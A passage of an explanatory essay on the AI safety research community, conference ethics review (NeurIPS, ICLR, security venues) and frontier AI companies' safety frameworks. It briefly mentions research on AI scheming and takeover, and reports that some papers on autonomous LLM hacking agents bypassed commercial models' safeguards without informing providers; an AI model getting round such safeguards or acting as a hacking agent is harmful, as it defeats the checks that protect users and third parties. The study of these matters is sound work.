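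The study shows how beliefs could spread, but it does not measure how many members changed their minds after joining. People who already worry about AI are more likely to join, so selection can mislead us here too. The study also appeared in a journal issue with a critical purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue's argument that a small group of industrialists seems to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications.

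Navaie notes that the community relies on trust and reputation, as the study documents, and sees a risk that its members will all come to think alike. He offers his research code as a remedy.

### Is the community too closed?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the AI safety field is insular. Many researchers, funders and company employees live and work in the same few places, often as friends or partners, so they may mistake agreement among themselves for truth. A small circle of donors connected to effective altruism funds much of the field. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the magazine has a reason to be gentle with the field, which makes its criticism more credible.

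Personal connections affect who enters the field. An independent researcher told Transformer that hiring someone he knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Something similar may happen at MATS, where references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other type, according to the unsigned analysis. These referees may be better judges of the work, but people who don't yet know anyone in the field are at a disadvantage.

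It may also affect the research. Researchers in language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, ignore mainstream publications and reinvent existing methods. Another group compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with studies from fifty years ago that tried to teach language to apes. The ape researchers wanted to see language and read too much into the animals' signs. The critics feared that safety researchers who expect AI to go rogue could make the same mistake.

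The defenders' best reply is that the community did not choose to be isolated. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered its concerns "very fringe". Few people were willing to work on the problem, so those who did were bound to know one another. The usual scientific safeguards are also slow and often work badly. Conferences take at least three months to publish a paper, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviewing.

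Members also disagree more than the criticism implies. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Many thought the main threat was an AI system with the wrong goals taking over, but more of them opposed such standard views than McLean had expected. MATS also considers the diversity of research topics when it chooses mentors. But people can disagree about how to prevent an AI takeover without questioning whether it is the right thing to worry about.

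### AI safety and AI ethics

The people most likely to question it belong to a separate community, usually called AI ethics, which studies harms that AI already causes, such as unfair decisions about loans or jobs. Ethics researchers say speculation about human extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Safety researchers object that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

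In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how rarely AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for terms typical of each field, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-author links were between researchers in the same community.

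The method somewhat exaggerates the divide. It classifies authors by their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so it tends to put them in the same field. About half of the authors in the network had published work that matched terms from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. Most of that figure arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, since it was still 52.9% when they shuffled the community labels at random. The distance between the communities is stronger evidence that they are partly separate. Five co-author steps connected 16.9% of pairs with one author from each community, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

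The split between AI safety and AI ethics research affects what newcomers learn to regard as safe practice. Those who train with safety researchers learn to attack a model in search of catastrophic failures, while those who train with ethics researchers learn to check whether it treats groups of people fairly. Both may think they have tested the model properly, and they may also learn to distrust each other's methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on responses from researchers in both communities, found that technical researchers were more likely to undervalue interviews, surveys and other studies of people, partly because they knew little about them. Such studies are needed to find out whether training changes people's behaviour.

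Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a definition under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Both a study of biased hiring software and one on AI takeover would qualify. They find the definition appealing but show that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field.

Roytburg and Miller want the two communities to work together. They suggest tests that require a model both to resist attacks and to treat groups fairly, so that a developer who had to pass one could not ignore either concern. They also want conferences to hold joint sessions for papers that technical and social scientists write together, with reviewers from both sides. Researchers need conferences to accept their papers, so they would have a reason to cooperate even if their training had taught them not to.

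## Do conference rules change research, or only papers?

Computer scientists publish their main results mostly at conferences, rather than in journals as most other scientists do. A young machine-learning researcher may need papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the field's three leading conferences, to get a good job. Since 2020, these conferences have used that power to make authors think about ethics. Authors have written thousands of paragraphs in response, but there is much less evidence that they do their research differently.

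### Broader impact statements

In early 2020, NeurIPS announced that every submission would need a broader impact statement on the work's possible effects on society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers wanted authors to consider "potential nefarious uses" as well as benefits. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical.

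Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers at the 2020 conference. The statements averaged 169 words. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on the model's ethical risks. The shortest was "Not applicable". About 10% of papers had a similar opt-out. The share was a quarter among theory papers but only 1% among papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

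Authors also emphasized benefits more than harms. The average statement used synonyms for "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this word count a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), a closer reading of 300 statements, supports the impression. It found that 30% mentioned efficiency, 24% bias or fairness, 19% privacy and 6% jobs. Some authors listed only benefits, and others added a brief warning at the end. Several who saw no consequences used the sentence NeurIPS had suggested for such cases. But some statements were specific. One genetics team warned that scores predicting disease risk work best for people of European ancestry, which could widen existing gaps in health.

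Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper, about the broader impact requirement. The vast majority of the 37 spent less than two hours on their statement. More than three quarters believed that nobody had taken the statements into account, and nearly 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the most valuable part was having to think the question through.

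Fifty volunteers cannot represent everyone behind more than 9,000 submissions, but their suspicion was reasonable. NeurIPS had promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement, but it had also said in its call for papers that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Authors had little to gain from a careful statement, and describing the risks honestly might have drawn a reviewer's attention to them.

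### Thirteen papers, then a checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS also let reviewers flag papers for ethics review. The organisers had recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who saw only flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews. Thirteen papers met both conditions, or roughly one in 700 submissions.

The conference rejected four of the 13 papers on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors make changes. Some of the seven had to discuss risks more clearly, while others had to remove problematic datasets, according to the organisers' account, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). Removing a dataset changes the research as well as the paper, so the process had some effect on how people worked. The post also warns that rejecting a paper because its authors broke professional ethics is close to rejecting it because reviewers dislike its question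 or its answer, and that outsiders could not see which criteria had decided the four cases.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Ashurst and colleagues quote the organisers as saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. NeurIPS (2021) presented the change as a way to cover more aspects of responsible research and make them part of writing the paper. In one item, authors report whether they have discussed any potential negative effects on society. They can put that discussion anywhere in the paper, which may encourage them to connect it to the work but also makes its quality harder to check. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, call the checklist long and tedious and argue that it makes ethics look like bureaucracy.

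The organisers expanded ethics review at the same time. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, whether or not it was likely to be accepted. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), who ran the process, call it "educational, not prohibitive" in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Eight papers had to meet ethical conditions before acceptance, and all did. The conference rejected one paper from the main track on ethical grounds, because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

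Whether a paper received a flag depended heavily on who reviewed it. Of the flagged papers, 97% had a flag from only one reviewer. As part of a wider experiment, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers received flags from both. That overlap is only a little better than chance, which would have produced less than one match on average.

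The ethics reviewers often disagreed with the flags too. At least one reviewer saw no ethical issue in 61% of the papers that received two ethics reviews, and both saw none in about 35%. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they found the results badly presented. A late keyword search also found papers that no reviewer had flagged, even though they used datasets withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons.

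Reviewers might raise ethical concerns more often when they are given clearer questions. NAACL (2021), a conference on language technology, gave its reviewers a list of ethics questions, and they referred 8% of main-track papers to its ethics committee, compared with 3% at NeurIPS. But the difference may also be partly due to subject matter, since papers about human language may raise more ethical questions than papers about optimisation.

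### What authors do after a flag and a rejection

A conference can require changes to a paper it wants to publish. If it rejects the paper, the authors can revise it and submit it elsewhere, to reviewers who may never learn of the ethical concerns raised in the first review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, September 2026) investigated what authors do after such a rejection.

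They chose ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with visible flags, to 1,100 in 2026. Of all the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

The team then checked which of those 1,857 had reappeared. Authors often change a paper's title, summary or list of co-authors, so the researchers searched a large catalogue of publications for similar titles, names and technical terms. They found 6,618 candidates, which they narrowed to 601 likely matches by ranking them. They then read each pair of papers and kept the 446 they judged to be the same project.

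For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They sorted the results into five categories.

| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms or a more modest claim | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
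| Mainly procedures, such as consent, oversight or access to data | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as the data, model or experiments | 5 | 1.1% |

In 76 papers (17%), the authors had therefore changed something about the research. Some had removed information that identified people, obtained consent, sought approval from an ethics board or added a safety test. In the other 370, they had changed only the wording or nothing.

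Some concerns require only a change of wording. If a reviewer asks whether the participants gave consent, and they did, the authors only need to add a sentence saying so. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers, and in six of them the practice in question already existed. They chose the 25 to cover a range of situations, so this doesn't show how common such cases are. Still, because such cases exist, we shouldn't read the 83% as the share of authors who ignored a real problem.

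ICLR lets authors reply to reviewers before the decision, and reviewers can raise their scores in response. In the review histories, authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but some of those concessions were missing from the next version of the paper. This looks like what Kelman called compliance, which lasts only as long as the person with power is watching. Nishi and colleagues do not count how often authors failed to follow through, so the pattern rests on their reading of a small, hand-picked set.

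Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics scored the paper higher than the others. An author in that position could reasonably conclude that the paper had failed for other reasons and that fixing the ethical problem would not get it accepted.

The team invited 25 authors to an interview, and three agreed. One said that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared them to a coin flip, which is close to what the NeurIPS experiment found about flags. The third had rewritten the introduction, cut a disputed part of the paper and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling, but thought that the main criticism had been about presentation. Someone comparing the two versions could easily have assumed that the extra labelling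 was a response to the ethics flag.

### How far could the 17% move?

The 17% figure covers only visible changes in papers that Nishi and colleagues could trace. It would be a good measure of the flags' effect only if no paper would have changed without a flag, every flag identified a real problem, and the projects they couldn't trace resembled the ones they could. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true, but we can estimate how much each one matters.

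Authors revise rejected papers for many reasons, and the study has no comparison group of similar papers without flags. If 10% of such papers also gained a safety test, a consent procedure or something similar by the time they reappeared, the flags would account for only about 7 of the 17 percentage points. If 17% did, the flags would account for none of them. Most of the 76 papers had changed in both methods and procedures, but their authors may have been taking the criticism seriously or rebuilding the project anyway.

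Groundless flags would have the opposite effect. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers saw no problem in 35% of cases. If the same share of ICLR's flags were groundless and none of those papers changed, the 76 changes came from about 288 papers with a real problem, a share of 26%. If we dismiss every flag that at least one of the two reviewers would have rejected, the share rises to 44%.

Abandoned projects are the largest unknown. An author who gives up a harmful project because of a flag has responded more strongly than one who adds a safety test, but leaves no second paper to find. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such cases. Of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers, 1,411 are unaccounted for. Many of their authors may still have been revising, since 44% of all the flags came from 2026, which left only months to publish again.

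The NeurIPS figures allow a rough guess at how many projects flags might end. Authors there withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all papers. If flags caused that whole difference at ICLR too, and everyone who withdrew because of a flag then dropped the project, flags would have ended about 225 projects (9% of 2,498). If 17% of the remaining 1,632 changed, flags would have affected 27% of the two groups combined. This estimate is probably too high, because authors often withdraw a weak paper to submit it elsewhere, and reviewers sometimes flag papers because they are weak.

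| Assumption | Calculation | Share affected by the flag |
|---|---|---|
| The count is right as it stands | 76 ÷ 446 | 17% |
| 5% would have changed without a flag | 17% − 5% | 12% |
| 10% would have changed without a flag | 17% − 10% | 7% |
| 35% of flags were groundless | 76 ÷ 288 | 26% |
| 61% of flags were groundless | 76 ÷ 174 | 44% |
| Flags ended 225 projects | (225 + 0.17 × 1,632) ÷ 1,857 | 27% |
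| No untraced project changed | 76 ÷ 1,857 | 4% |
| Flags changed or ended every untraced project | (76 + 1,411) ÷ 1,857 | 80% |

The last two rows are arithmetic limits, and I know of no reason to expect either. Each of the more moderate assumptions alone leaves the share below half. Combining the two most generous of them, 61% groundless flags and 225 abandoned projects that all had real problems, would raise it to about 61%. The study therefore shows that in nearly half of the traced projects, an author could receive a flag and later publish the work with no visible sign of having responded, but it does not prove that flags rarely change research.

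The study also leaves out the 641 flagged ICLR papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Flags may have worked better on those papers, because conferences have the most influence over papers they are about to accept, as the eight conditional acceptances at NeurIPS showed.

### Computer security had the argument earlier

Researchers in computer security have worried about research ethics for longer, because their studies can harm people. They break into systems, watch criminals at work and find flaws that others could exploit. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) traced how the field's four leading conferences responded. They analysed 99 calls for papers, searched the papers published from 2000 to 2024 for terms related to ethics, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers.

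The first disputes were about botnets, networks of computers that criminals have hijacked. Researchers may have to infiltrate a botnet to study it, and by 2009 people in the field were arguing in print about whether that was acceptable. Others disagreed about using stolen personal data that hackers had posted online. The conferences were still small enough for the whole programme committee, the group that chooses the papers, to discuss every submission in one room. People who were there say ethics was an implicit question in those meetings.

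Workshops on the subject around 2010 led to the Menlo Report of 2012, which set out ethical principles for research on information technology: respect persons, do good and avoid harm, distribute benefits and burdens fairly, and respect the law and the public interest. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees found the report hard to put into practice. It also spread slowly. USENIX Security added one sentence about ethics to its call for papers in 2013, and the other three conferences followed between 2015 and 2017, but none of the four mentioned the Menlo Report until 2022.

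Two scandals showed that reviewers cannot undo a study that has already been run. In one, a 2015 study called Encore, researchers measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent. Critics feared for users in countries with repressive governments. After long debates, a networking conference published the paper with a statement on its first page about the ethical controversy. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees thought such a statement warned other researchers not to do the same. Others thought it set a bad precedent, and one noted that copies of papers circulate online without it.

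The other scandal became known as "Hypocrite Commits" (a commit is a change to a program's code). Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed changes to Linux, a widely used open-source operating system, without first asking the volunteers who maintain it. IEEE S&P, one of the four leading conferences, accepted the paper for 2021, and the Linux community protested. Rejecting the paper would have denied the researchers a publication, but the volunteers had already spent time on code that the researchers knew was flawed.

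IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees the following year, and a third conference, NDSS, now has one too. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members examine it, question the authors and make a recommendation to the programme chairs, who decide. Nine interviewees mentioned Hypocrite Commits when explaining the change. One senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way. Submissions had also more than doubled since 2020, so reviewers could no longer discuss them together in one room.

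### Writing about ethics before anyone had to

Words related to ethics were almost absent from security papers until the late 2000s. By 2024, they appeared in 22.3% of papers at the four conferences, from 16.5% at ACM CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. None of the four required every paper to include an ethics section at the time, so these authors had more choice about what to write than authors at NeurIPS in 2020.

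This is better evidence of a norm than a compulsory paragraph would be, but it is still only evidence about what researchers write. A paper counted if it contained just one listed term, such as a mention of a review board. Authors may have added the passage because a reviewer asked for it, and all four conferences already mentioned ethics in their calls for papers. The share could also have grown because more researchers were studying people, work that routinely includes ethics sections. Hantke and colleagues list several of these problems and use the count only as background.

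One senior interviewee gave a more direct sign of change, saying of questionable studies from "15 years ago" that "we can't do them today". This is one person's impression, but it concerns what researchers do. It is also what we would expect if 15 years of argument had changed what researchers in the field consider acceptable. NeurIPS, by contrast, introduced its requirement in a single announcement, before most machine-learning researchers had argued about these questions with their colleagues.

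### When the section became compulsory

USENIX Security made an ethics section mandatory for every paper in 2025. The organisers had noticed that the worst problems often came from authors who did not realise that ethics applied to their work, and a voluntary section would never reach them. They allowed an extra page for the section. Papers without ethical risks needed only a short explanation of why there were none.

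The rule caught many people off guard. Hantke and colleagues report that over 20% of submissions in the first cycle were rejected, primarily because they lacked the section. This figure presumably covers only papers rejected without a full review, since leading conferences eventually reject most submissions. One programme chair said of the rule that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it".

More than half of the interviewees nevertheless said that ethics sections helped them reflect. One had thought harder about ethics for USENIX Security than for any other conference, and now uses that ethics section as a starting point for new papers. But two junior researchers described repeating phrases from other papers or having a chatbot write the section. A senior researcher compared the danger to that of strict password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Chatbots make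 it almost effortless to decouple the ethics section from the research, because a researcher can now produce a plausible page on ethics without thinking about the subject.

Barnett and colleagues found a similar trade-off in research on AI and music. At the ISMIR conference, authors could add an optional page on ethics. Only 37 of 133 papers had one in 2024, but 29 of those discussed ethical consequences of the work. At the NIME conference, an ethics statement was compulsory, and 49 of 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 included it. Many of these statements were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the guidelines, which covered matters such as funding and consent. The two conferences attract different kinds of work, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. But NIME authors did address the topics in the guidelines, which suggests that organisers should choose those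 topics carefully.

### Recognising a danger without reducing it

Papers on AI hacking agents are a good test of what such sections contain. In these agents, a language model plans and carries out attacks on computers by itself. Researchers build them to help defenders find weaknesses, but a criminal could use the same system to attack a hospital. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined what 54 papers on such agents, published between 2023 and 2026, reported about ethics.

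In 57% of the papers, the authors recognised that others could misuse the work. Only 15% described a concrete measure to prevent this, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. By contrast, 91% described how the researchers had kept the agent from causing damage during their own experiments. In 17%, the researchers had bypassed a commercial language model's safeguards, and none of them reported telling the model's provider.

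The gap between 57% and 15% depends partly on definitions. Counting general advice, such as keeping systems up to date, raises the share of papers with some protective measure to about a third. In 43% of the papers, the authors did not mention whether they had released their code, and some may have kept it private for safety. Happe and Cito also tried the most charitable reading they could think of, counting all these omissions as caution and all laboratory precautions as awareness of misuse. A gap remained even then, with 96% of the papers showing awareness and 70% showing protection.

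Recognising misuse may still have done some good. Among authors who mentioned it, 52% offered defenders at least general advice, compared with 9% of those who did not. They also offered concrete measures more often, 23% against 4%, but in a sample of this size that difference could be due to chance. Careful authors may also do both anyway, without writing about misuse having prompted them to offer advice.

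Most of the 54 papers predate the latest conference rules, and only 37% had a separate ethics section. For 2026, IEEE S&P joined USENIX Security in requiring one. Happe and Cito predict that authors will be able to meet most of the new requirements by describing who might be harmed, without protecting them. They want conferences to ask instead what concrete steps authors took and what danger remains. Authors can still answer poorly, but these questions are harder to answer with phrases from another paper.

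### Should review come earlier?

By the time a conference reviews a paper, the authors have usually collected their data and finished most of their experiments. Reviewers can still make them withdraw a dataset, tell a company about a flaw in its product, restrict access to dangerous code or admit a risk. They can also reject the paper, which deprives the authors of a reward and shows others what the field will not accept. But they cannot get consent from people who have already taken part without knowing it, or stop an author from putting the same work online.

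Rejection also works poorly when conferences disagree. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees had seen a leading security conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Two others thought this mattered little, because work published at a less prestigious venue has almost no impact. That may be true of an academic's career, but someone looking for a hacking tool won't care where its description was published.

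Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper. Reviewers could then question a plan for collecting data while the authors can still change it. University ethics boards already review plans in advance, but they mainly protect people who take part in research, so a board may have no grounds to question a hacking agent that researchers test only on their own machines.

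Security researchers have some experience with early advice. Two senior interviewees recalled a service that authors could consult about a paper's ethics. It closed because few people used it, and the authors who most needed advice tended not to know they needed it. Making consultation compulsory would solve that problem but create a great deal of work. At NeurIPS in 2021, 105 ethics reviewers handled about five papers each. At that rate, giving each of the 9,122 submissions two ethics reviews would have taken about 3,650 reviewers.

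Early review does not guarantee useful answers, either. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when applying for grants. Very few mentioned effects on the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who went beyond such matters had brought in specialists from other disciplines. An early ethics submission might be as superficial as a late one if authors have to write it without such help.

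A conference could keep the work manageable by asking every author a few factual questions, such as whether the study involves people, live systems or tools that could be misused to cause harm. Ethics reviewers would examine only the plans that raised a concern, plus a random sample of the others to catch false answers.

The other main proposal is to carry ethics flags over when a paper is resubmitted. Authors would have to tell the new conference, in confidence, what kind of ethical concern earlier reviewers had raised, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then review the concern afresh. This would make it riskier to promise a change and then drop it, and it would need far fewer reviewers than examining every project at the start.

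Nishi and colleagues have good reason to want to keep this information from the ordinary reviewers. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process* describes a trial with 134 junior reviewers that tested whether knowing about an earlier rejection biases them. Notes from a talk on peer review by Yildiz, in *Peer reviewing in ML*, report that such knowledge significantly lowers a reviewer's score. Many flags are groundless, so if the record of them were open, reviewers could punish authors repeatedly for one reviewer's mistake. The new ethics reviewer would therefore need the power to clear a paper permanently.

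Authors could also choose not to tell another conference about a flag. That conference could check for flags from ICLR, which publishes its reviews, but NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only if the authors agree. The conferences would therefore have to share records, and the leading security conferences have so far struggled even to agree on common ethics rules. Half of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees complained that a single conference's guidelines change from year to year.

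Flags that follow a paper would mostly extend the time that somebody is watching its authors. That would be useful, and conferences could introduce flags sooner than early review, but authors who comply because they are being watched may go back to their old ways on the next project. Early review is more likely to change how they plan research, because it reaches them while they are still making decisions. A conference could test this by offering early review to a random half of the authors who plan studies with people or live systems, then comparing the methods that both halves used. The half without early review would be the comparison group that the ICLR study lacked.

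## Did AI companies adopt safety frameworks out of conviction, imitation or pressure?

A frontier AI company's safety framework sets out what the company promises to test and when it promises to hold a model back. By late 2025, twelve companies had published one. The first did so before anyone required it, which suggests some conviction, but most of the others published theirs after promising governments they would. Competition has since led some companies to weaken their promises, so we need to explain separately why companies adopt frameworks and whether they keep to them.

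### How the frameworks spread

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a good framework should work. The company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses a warning sign, such as a test result showing that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the level of protection the model needs once that sign appears. If the company can't reach that level, it stops developing or releasing the model until it can.

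Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several smaller companies published theirs that month. Some signatories missed the deadline and faced no consequences.

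Few Chinese developers took part in the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments on safety teams, red-teaming and other measures through a Chinese industry alliance. None of the twelve safety frameworks published by late 2025 came from a Chinese company.

Companies keep revising these documents. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The most disputed revision was version 3.0, in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment to pause its progress on capabilities under certain conditions.

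### What each explanation predicts

Conviction, imitation and pressure can each lead a company to publish a safety framework, but they should leave different evidence. Pressure here means any outside reward or penalty, such as a government's request or the loss of customers.

| | Conviction | Imitation | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the company comes to see the danger | Soon after a company it admires | Just before a deadline |
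| Wording | Its own, where it disagrees with others | Close to the leader's | Close to what the authority asked for |
| Strength | Specific promises that may prove expensive | The visible parts, without the burdensome ones | The least that will satisfy the authority |
| When a rival weakens its policy | The company keeps its own | It follows the rival | It keeps what the authority demands and may drop the rest |

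Anthropic's timing best fits conviction, though governments were already paying attention. Two months before publishing its policy, Anthropic was one of seven companies that made safety promises to the White House. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities but not to decide in advance when to stop, so Anthropic's policy went further than the government had asked. OpenAI published too early to be responding to the Seoul summit. It may have been copying Anthropic, or its staff may have been working on the same idea, since Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and researchers at the two companies knew one another. The rush to publish frameworks in February 2025 looks like a response to pressure.

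Similar wording is weak evidence that companies imitated each other. Most frameworks focus on the same few dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, and many use the same vague phrases, such as "as appropriate". But the Seoul commitments set out what a framework should contain, so two companies could have produced similar documents without reading each other's.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

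Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, provide the best evidence on how strong the promises are. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

Low scores are unsurprising when a two-year-old type of document is compared with the practice of industries that have managed disasters for decades. The researchers therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each of the 65 criteria. The peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score.

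| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treatment: what the company does about a risk | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identification: which risks it looks for | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysis: how much risk it accepts and how it measures it | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The frameworks are public, so a typical company could have tripled its score by borrowing from its rivals' frameworks. Instead, companies adopted the same kind of document but left out the strongest parts, as one would expect if they were imitating each other or responding to pressure that carried no penalty. But a company that doesn't train the most capable models might see no need for the most demanding safeguards, and companies can sincerely disagree about what works.

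These excuses are weakest for governance, where the gap is widest. A company can appoint an executive in charge of risk without any scientific breakthrough, yet only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Three others mentioned something similar, and the remaining eight scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit, in which staff who did not do the work check whether it followed the rules.

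All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many wrote that they would avoid "severe" harm or keep risk "acceptable" without defining these words. A company that promises to withhold any model with unacceptable risks could therefore release one that can help with hacking and say it found the risk acceptable, and no outsider could prove that it broke its promise. Most companies also kept drastic steps such as pausing development optional, and did not make clear who would have the final say.

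Risk culture is one of six topics the assessment covers under governance. But Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so even full marks would show only that a company had described a good culture. They acknowledge that practice may be better or worse than the text. Their benchmark also comes from a proposal led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the assessment, and another group might have chosen or weighted the criteria differently. Different weights could change the ranking, but they wouldn't explain why so many companies left out measures that a rival had already shown to be possible.

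### Same promise, different results

Government pressure does not seem to be the whole explanation, because companies that made the same promise to the White House behaved quite differently. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a study of 16 companies that had signed the commitments, seven in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024.

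The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company hired outsiders to attack its models. A company earned a point for each indicator it had published evidence of meeting by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier tended to do better.

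On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks, so most of the promises were achievable. Companies scored worst, averaging only 17%, on securing model weights, which a thief could copy and run without any safeguards. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

The scores are a better measure of what companies disclosed than of what they did. A company that scored zero on weight security may have protected its weights but said nothing about it to avoid helping thieves, and the White House had asked for public reports on only one of the eight commitments. Some signatories also did little model development, so weight security mattered less to them.

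Compliance scores also don't measure what the promises changed. OpenAI hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing. A company that signs up to what it already does will score well without changing anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months on what they have done about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

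Scoring the companies again on the same 30 indicators could help show why they acted. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, just after the period that the study covers. The companies' promises remained in place, but the administration that had obtained them was gone. If companies had since stopped publishing safety tests, this would suggest that many had acted to please the White House. If nothing had changed, habit, conviction or some other pressure would be a more likely explanation.

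### When a rival weakens its policy

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge the risk of their own models partly by what competitors have released. OpenAI, for example, revised its framework in April 2025 to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A clause like this can be reasonable since, as with staged release, holding back one model may prevent little harm if a similar one is already available. But it also allows standards to fall without anyone deciding that they should. For example, three companies might each test new models for two months and reserve the right to match their rivals. If one cuts its tests to a month because a product is late, the second might do the same to keep up, and the third might then cut its own tests, citing both rivals. The second and third would be following their policies,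 even though no company had concluded that a month was enough.

Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Companies often published no record of their changes, so outsiders had trouble telling whether they had learned something or had become less willing to keep their commitments. Anthropic does better on this point because its website links to earlier versions of its policy and to marked-up copies showing what changed.

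Outsiders can't see the motive for a change in a marked-up copy. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in 2026, blames competition for the removal of the pause commitment. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argues that a sincere belief in safety can lead to the same decision. If employees think their company is more careful than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises that help. By this account, Anthropic gave way to competitive pressure partly because of its convictions. The last row of predictions is therefore less decisive than it looks, since a company with strong convictions may also weaken its policy when it falls behind.

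### When a promise becomes law

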